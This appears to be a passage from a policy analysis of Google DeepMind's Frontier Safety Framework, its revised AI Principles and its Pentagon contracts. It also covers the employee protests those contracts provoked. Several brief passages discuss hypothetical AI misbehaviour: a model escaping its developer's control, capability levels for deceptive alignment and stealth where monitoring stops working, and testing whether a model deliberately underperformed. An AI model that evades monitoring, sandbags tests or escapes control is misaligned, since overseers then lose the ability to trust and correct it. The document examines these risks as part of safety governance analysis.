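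This is a good argument when several companies have equally capable models. It is much weaker when Google is ahead, because Google's model is the only one with the dangerous ability and Google's security is all that keeps thieves from getting it. The argument also works poorly for loss of control. If Google's model escaped its control, the harm would be just as great even if a competitor had been careless too.

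Every company could write the same clause and wait for the others. Google doesn't say how many companies would have to act, how similar their protocols would have to be, or who would decide. METR has counted twelve developers with published safety policies, so Google could hardly claim to be acting alone, but those policies may not be similar to Google's. A better clause would name the condition, for instance that Google will move to SL 4 once certain competitors commit to do the same, which would give those competitors a reason to act. The current clause shows why Hassabis wanted international rules and how a company can use the lack of them as an excuse.

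### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the framework. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against unsafe AI development, reports in its timeline *Open Letter Background Information* that anyone could use the model for free, but that Google published nothing about its safety tests at the time. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, a document describing a model and its tests, because the company considered the release "experimental".

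Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed to Google's July 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases that advanced the state of the art. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. A short card came out after 22 days. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson told the magazine it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. According to TIME, Google added a 17-page document with specific test results on 28 April.

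In August, British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts and with Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute received it only after the release.

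Google didn't break the framework by publishing its report late, because version 2.0 doesn't require it to publish test results. Google can also fairly say that promising a report doesn't necessarily mean promising it on the day of release. But it is hard to see why a model that anyone could use should count as an experiment, and a report that comes a month late can't help outsiders judge whether the release was safe.

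Version 2.0 of the framework requires an approved safety case only before "general availability", which Google defines as public release "intended for production use" without significant restrictions. If a model labelled "experimental" had reached a Critical Capability Level, Google could have argued that the rule didn't apply.

### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google closed most of that loophole in September 2025, when version 3.0 extended the rule to "external deployments" in general. It also closed the gap for models used inside the company. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that a model that reaches one of the research levels now needs a safety case before Google deploys it internally on a large scale. The paper also announces a new CCL for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs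 and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Version 3.0 is looser in other respects. In version 2.0, a model reached the first research level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, with doubling as the example. Google removed "can" and the example. It argues that nobody is likely to put much more effort into using AI for research than Google itself, so its own rate of progress is good evidence. That is probably right, but a model now reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

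Google also removed the sentence about a hold, although it still implies one by listing conditions that a model should meet before further development or deployment. It removed the clause that made adoption depend on rivals too, but the criteria for approving a release mention them. If another company's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards against misuse, Google may count this as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The new wording may matter more in practice than the old clause did, because it applies to individual releases.

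Google DeepMind published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on 17 April 2026, and it is the latest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. It adds two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and is almost identical to the old first level for deceptive alignment. Version 3.0 called that old level illustrative, but Google now promises regular risk assessments once a model reaches the new one, including assessments of high-risk uses inside the company. Version 3.1 drops the old second level, at which monitoring no longer works.

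Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But Google may now respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. This makes sense if a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means the company can make an alert less sensitive after a model triggers it.

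Outside assessments have been mixed. One early post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, called the latest version a "meaningful improvement" and praised the tracked levels and the stricter security. The researcher also criticised the new section on governance, which doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague", though this is arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

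### What the tests have found

Google's published results so far are mostly about cyberattack alerts. According to the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCLs for autonomy, uplift or instrumental reasoning. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated the detail of Google's biological and chemical results for that model as moderate, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as high. The November edition reports that a Google model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift without reaching either cyber CCL. This was almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both CCLs come from version 2.0 of the framework.

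Gemini 3 Pro, which Google tested under version 3.0, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An alert is supposed to mean that a model may reach the CCL before the next tests, yet successive models reached the alert threshold and stayed below the CCL. Perhaps Google set a cautious threshold, as it should. But the CCL also became harder to measure. The criterion in version 2.0 was whether a model made serious attacks ten times cheaper, while in version 3.0 it is whether the model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which leaves more to judgement.

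Google was more careful with its next generation of models. On 30 September 2026, it initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and is more than 90 pages long, while the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was short. The report covers outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and whether the model deliberately did badly on tests.

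Google also reported finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Argon would therefore not have reached the first research level, which since version 3.0 has required that the acceleration has already happened.

On 28 October Google introduced a stronger model. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised the model's "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Earlier Gemini models had repeatedly set off alerts in cybersecurity.

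## The revised AI principles and the end of the weapons pledge

The Frontier Safety Framework covers what others might do with Google's models and what the models might do on their own, while Google's AI Principles govern which projects the company takes on. When Google rewrote the principles on 4 February 2025, it removed the weapons pledge it had made in 2018 after a staff revolt.

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

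Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. In April 2018 thousands of employees (more than 4,000, according to Digital Trends) signed a petition asking Pichai to end the work. Dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published the first AI Principles.

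In them, Google set seven objectives, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias. It then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
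- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the first of the four items had an exception, which let Google go ahead with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai didn't rule out military customers, though, and said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Google also dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner credits the principles for that decision. Turner was a research scientist at the laboratory until he resigned over its military work.

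The pledge was open to interpretation. Google could have argued that Maven's principal purpose was to interpret video, while its critics could have argued that it was to find targets. The pledge also did not stop Google's cloud business from selling to armed forces. TIME reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts, which they considered a breach of its own written rules.

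### What the new text leaves to judgement

The 2025 principles have three headings: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". They don't include a list of things that Google won't build. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the core of the principles as pursuing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

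This test already appeared in the first of the 2018 objectives and in the exception for risky technologies. In 2025 Google removed the prohibitions that had accompanied it, so Google now uses the test to decide cases that the prohibitions used to settle. Google also promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Under its 2018 AI principles, Google would have had to refuse an allied army's request for software that finds enemy gun positions in drone footage and sends the coordinates to its artillery, because the software would directly facilitate injury. This would have applied even if the ally was a democracy defending itself.

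Under the 2025 principles, Google would have to weigh the request. The software might shorten the war, and more accurate fire might spare civilians. The software might also make mistakes, or a later government might use it in a worse war. International law wouldn't settle the matter, since armies can use targeting software lawfully. Two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the principles, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that Google had broken them.

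The old rule had drawbacks too. It would have stopped Google from helping an invaded country aim its air defences at crewed bombers, even though many people would approve of such help. But anyone could check whether Google was following the rule.

### The argument for the change

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Hassabis announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that doesn't mention the weapons pledge.

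They begin by claiming that AI has become a general-purpose technology, which billions of people use and countless organisations build on. This is relevant to weapons because a company that sells a general model can't foresee everything a customer will do with it. But the pledge was about the purpose and implementation of a technology, and the 2018 principles already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom work. The claim gave Google a reason to explain how the pledge applied to general models, but not a reason to drop it.

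Google next cites "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". This is relevant to weapons only if leadership is partly military, which it probably is, since better AI may give an army an advantage. Even so, Google had competed for seven years with the pledge in place.

Manyika and Hassabis also believe that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. This belief would support an exception to the pledge for democratic governments, but Google removed the pledge for all customers.

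Their last premise is that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". This is the only premise directly about defence, and Google already allowed some defence work, including cybersecurity. To justify weapons, Manyika and Hassabis would also have to show that democracies need Google's help to build them. That may well be true, but they don't argue for it.

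Even if all four premises are true, they support narrowing the pledge at most. Google could have allowed weapons for democratic governments and still refused to work on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The premises give even less reason to drop the surveillance pledge, since it covered only surveillance that violated accepted norms, which a government that respects human rights shouldn't need.

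### The defence in Paris

Hassabis defended the change during the summit. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He argued that the world had changed, since capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available and "Western democratic values are under threat". He said Google was therefore "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. He remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, though he said some countries were building them.

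If an army can get a similar model elsewhere, Google prevents little harm by refusing, but it also contributes little by agreeing. His examples weaken his case more, because Google had explicitly allowed cybersecurity work for armed forces in 2018, and defence against biological attacks wouldn't have broken the pledge either.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, explained the change more directly at a staff meeting on 12 February. Pichai read out a summary of employees' questions that ended with "Why did we remove this section?" Walker replied that some of the "strict prohibitions" in the old principles "don't jibe well with the more nuanced conversations that we're having now", according to NBC Philadelphia. He said he had worked on the change with Hassabis, Manyika and others since 2024. The work therefore began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, although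 Google published the result two weeks after his return.

In his answer, Walker at least acknowledged that Google had given up firm rules. He didn't say which conversations the prohibitions had hindered, and without an example it is hard to judge whether a narrower pledge would have been enough.

### The promise to DeepMind

The change was especially awkward for Hassabis because of the terms on which he had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo said to him that the pledge had been in a signed contract, Hassabis did not dispute it. The reported pledge was broader than Google's 2018 pledge because it covered all military use.

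Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also distinguished "commoditized" technology, which anyone can get, from "bespoke" work, which Google planned to concentrate in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

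Under that distinction, his position is that Google would build special tools only for defence, while armies could buy its general models much as they buy other software. Yet Google didn't write this limit into its principles, and a general model can also help choose targets.

Hassabis then said, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because Google had always weighed benefits against risks. This goes further than what he told Axios. His own values could have stayed the same, but Google's rules had plainly changed. Turner objects that weighing each case as it comes isn't a principle, because a principle is a commitment made in advance so that people can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right about prohibitions, but a requirement that benefits substantially outweigh risks is still a kind of standard, though a weak one when the company does the weighing in private.

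### The senators' letter

On 19 February 2025, Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They objected that the new language gave no guidelines on which technologies Google would or wouldn't develop, and that the announcement hadn't mentioned the removal of the pledge. They asked whether Google was already building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated accepted norms, and how it would carry out the "appropriate human oversight" promised in the new principles. They also asked whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before doing anything the 2018 principles ruled out, and requested answers by 7 March.

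Google had said little in public by then. When the news agency AFP asked about the dropped pledge, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

### Google's work for the Pentagon

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", well beyond the work that Pichai listed in 2018. All four contracts also provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information.

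The Pentagon then pressed its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in February 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products. The company challenged the label in court.

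Google agreed to a classified deal, which the press reported on 27 April 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon, also now called the War Department, listed Google among eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, quotes the department as saying the models would help to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". The letter criticises the department for failing to tell Congress and the public how it uses such tools.

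Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that under Google's agreement, its AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but OpenAI had published less of its text, and other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

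If the Pentagon wanted to use Gemini to choose targets with no one checking the results, and its lawyers considered this legal, Google could point out that the contract advises against it but couldn't veto the decision. If Gemini's safeguards blocked the task, Google would have to adjust them. On a classified network, Google might never find out about the use. One Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, but worried that the terms would set a precedent for later systems.

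The deal is also a problem for the test Google now relies on. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the model. Google could answer that it weighs the likely uses together, and that many of them are routine. This is reasonable for office software, but it means Google judges once, before signing, and can't revise that judgement if the worst uses turn out to be common.

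The 2018 pledge might not have ruled out the whole deal, since injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. But Google would have needed a binding exclusion for weapons, roughly like Anthropic's. Anthropic's contract shows that a company could work for the Pentagon and keep firm limits, at least for a time. The Pentagon's response also shows that Google had a serious commercial reason to give way.

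Google still turns down some work. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. The review could work in that case because the project's purpose was clear from the start.

### The staff response

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate them. Turner never received an assessment. He also organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. Dean and Hassabis had both pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that they couldn't honour that pledge while building models for a customer that wanted such weapons. They could reply that not forbidding a use is different from supporting it, though Google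 knew from Anthropic's dispute which uses were at stake.

More than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai before the deal became public. They wrote that the only way to be sure Google wouldn't be involved in such harms was "to reject any classified workloads". More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, still far fewer than in 2018. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

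Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, which was not the case with Maven.

The protests continued. In May, UK staff voted to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. Dean left in August, the day Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive, but Turner notes that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) lists "a bruising internal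 fight over defense contracts" among the laboratory's troubles that summer, along with delayed models and other departures.

In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for power grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the United States and Israel. The Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had left earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI and to have no power to veto those uses, according to *“我为自己的工作感到羞耻”* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against the AI Principles.
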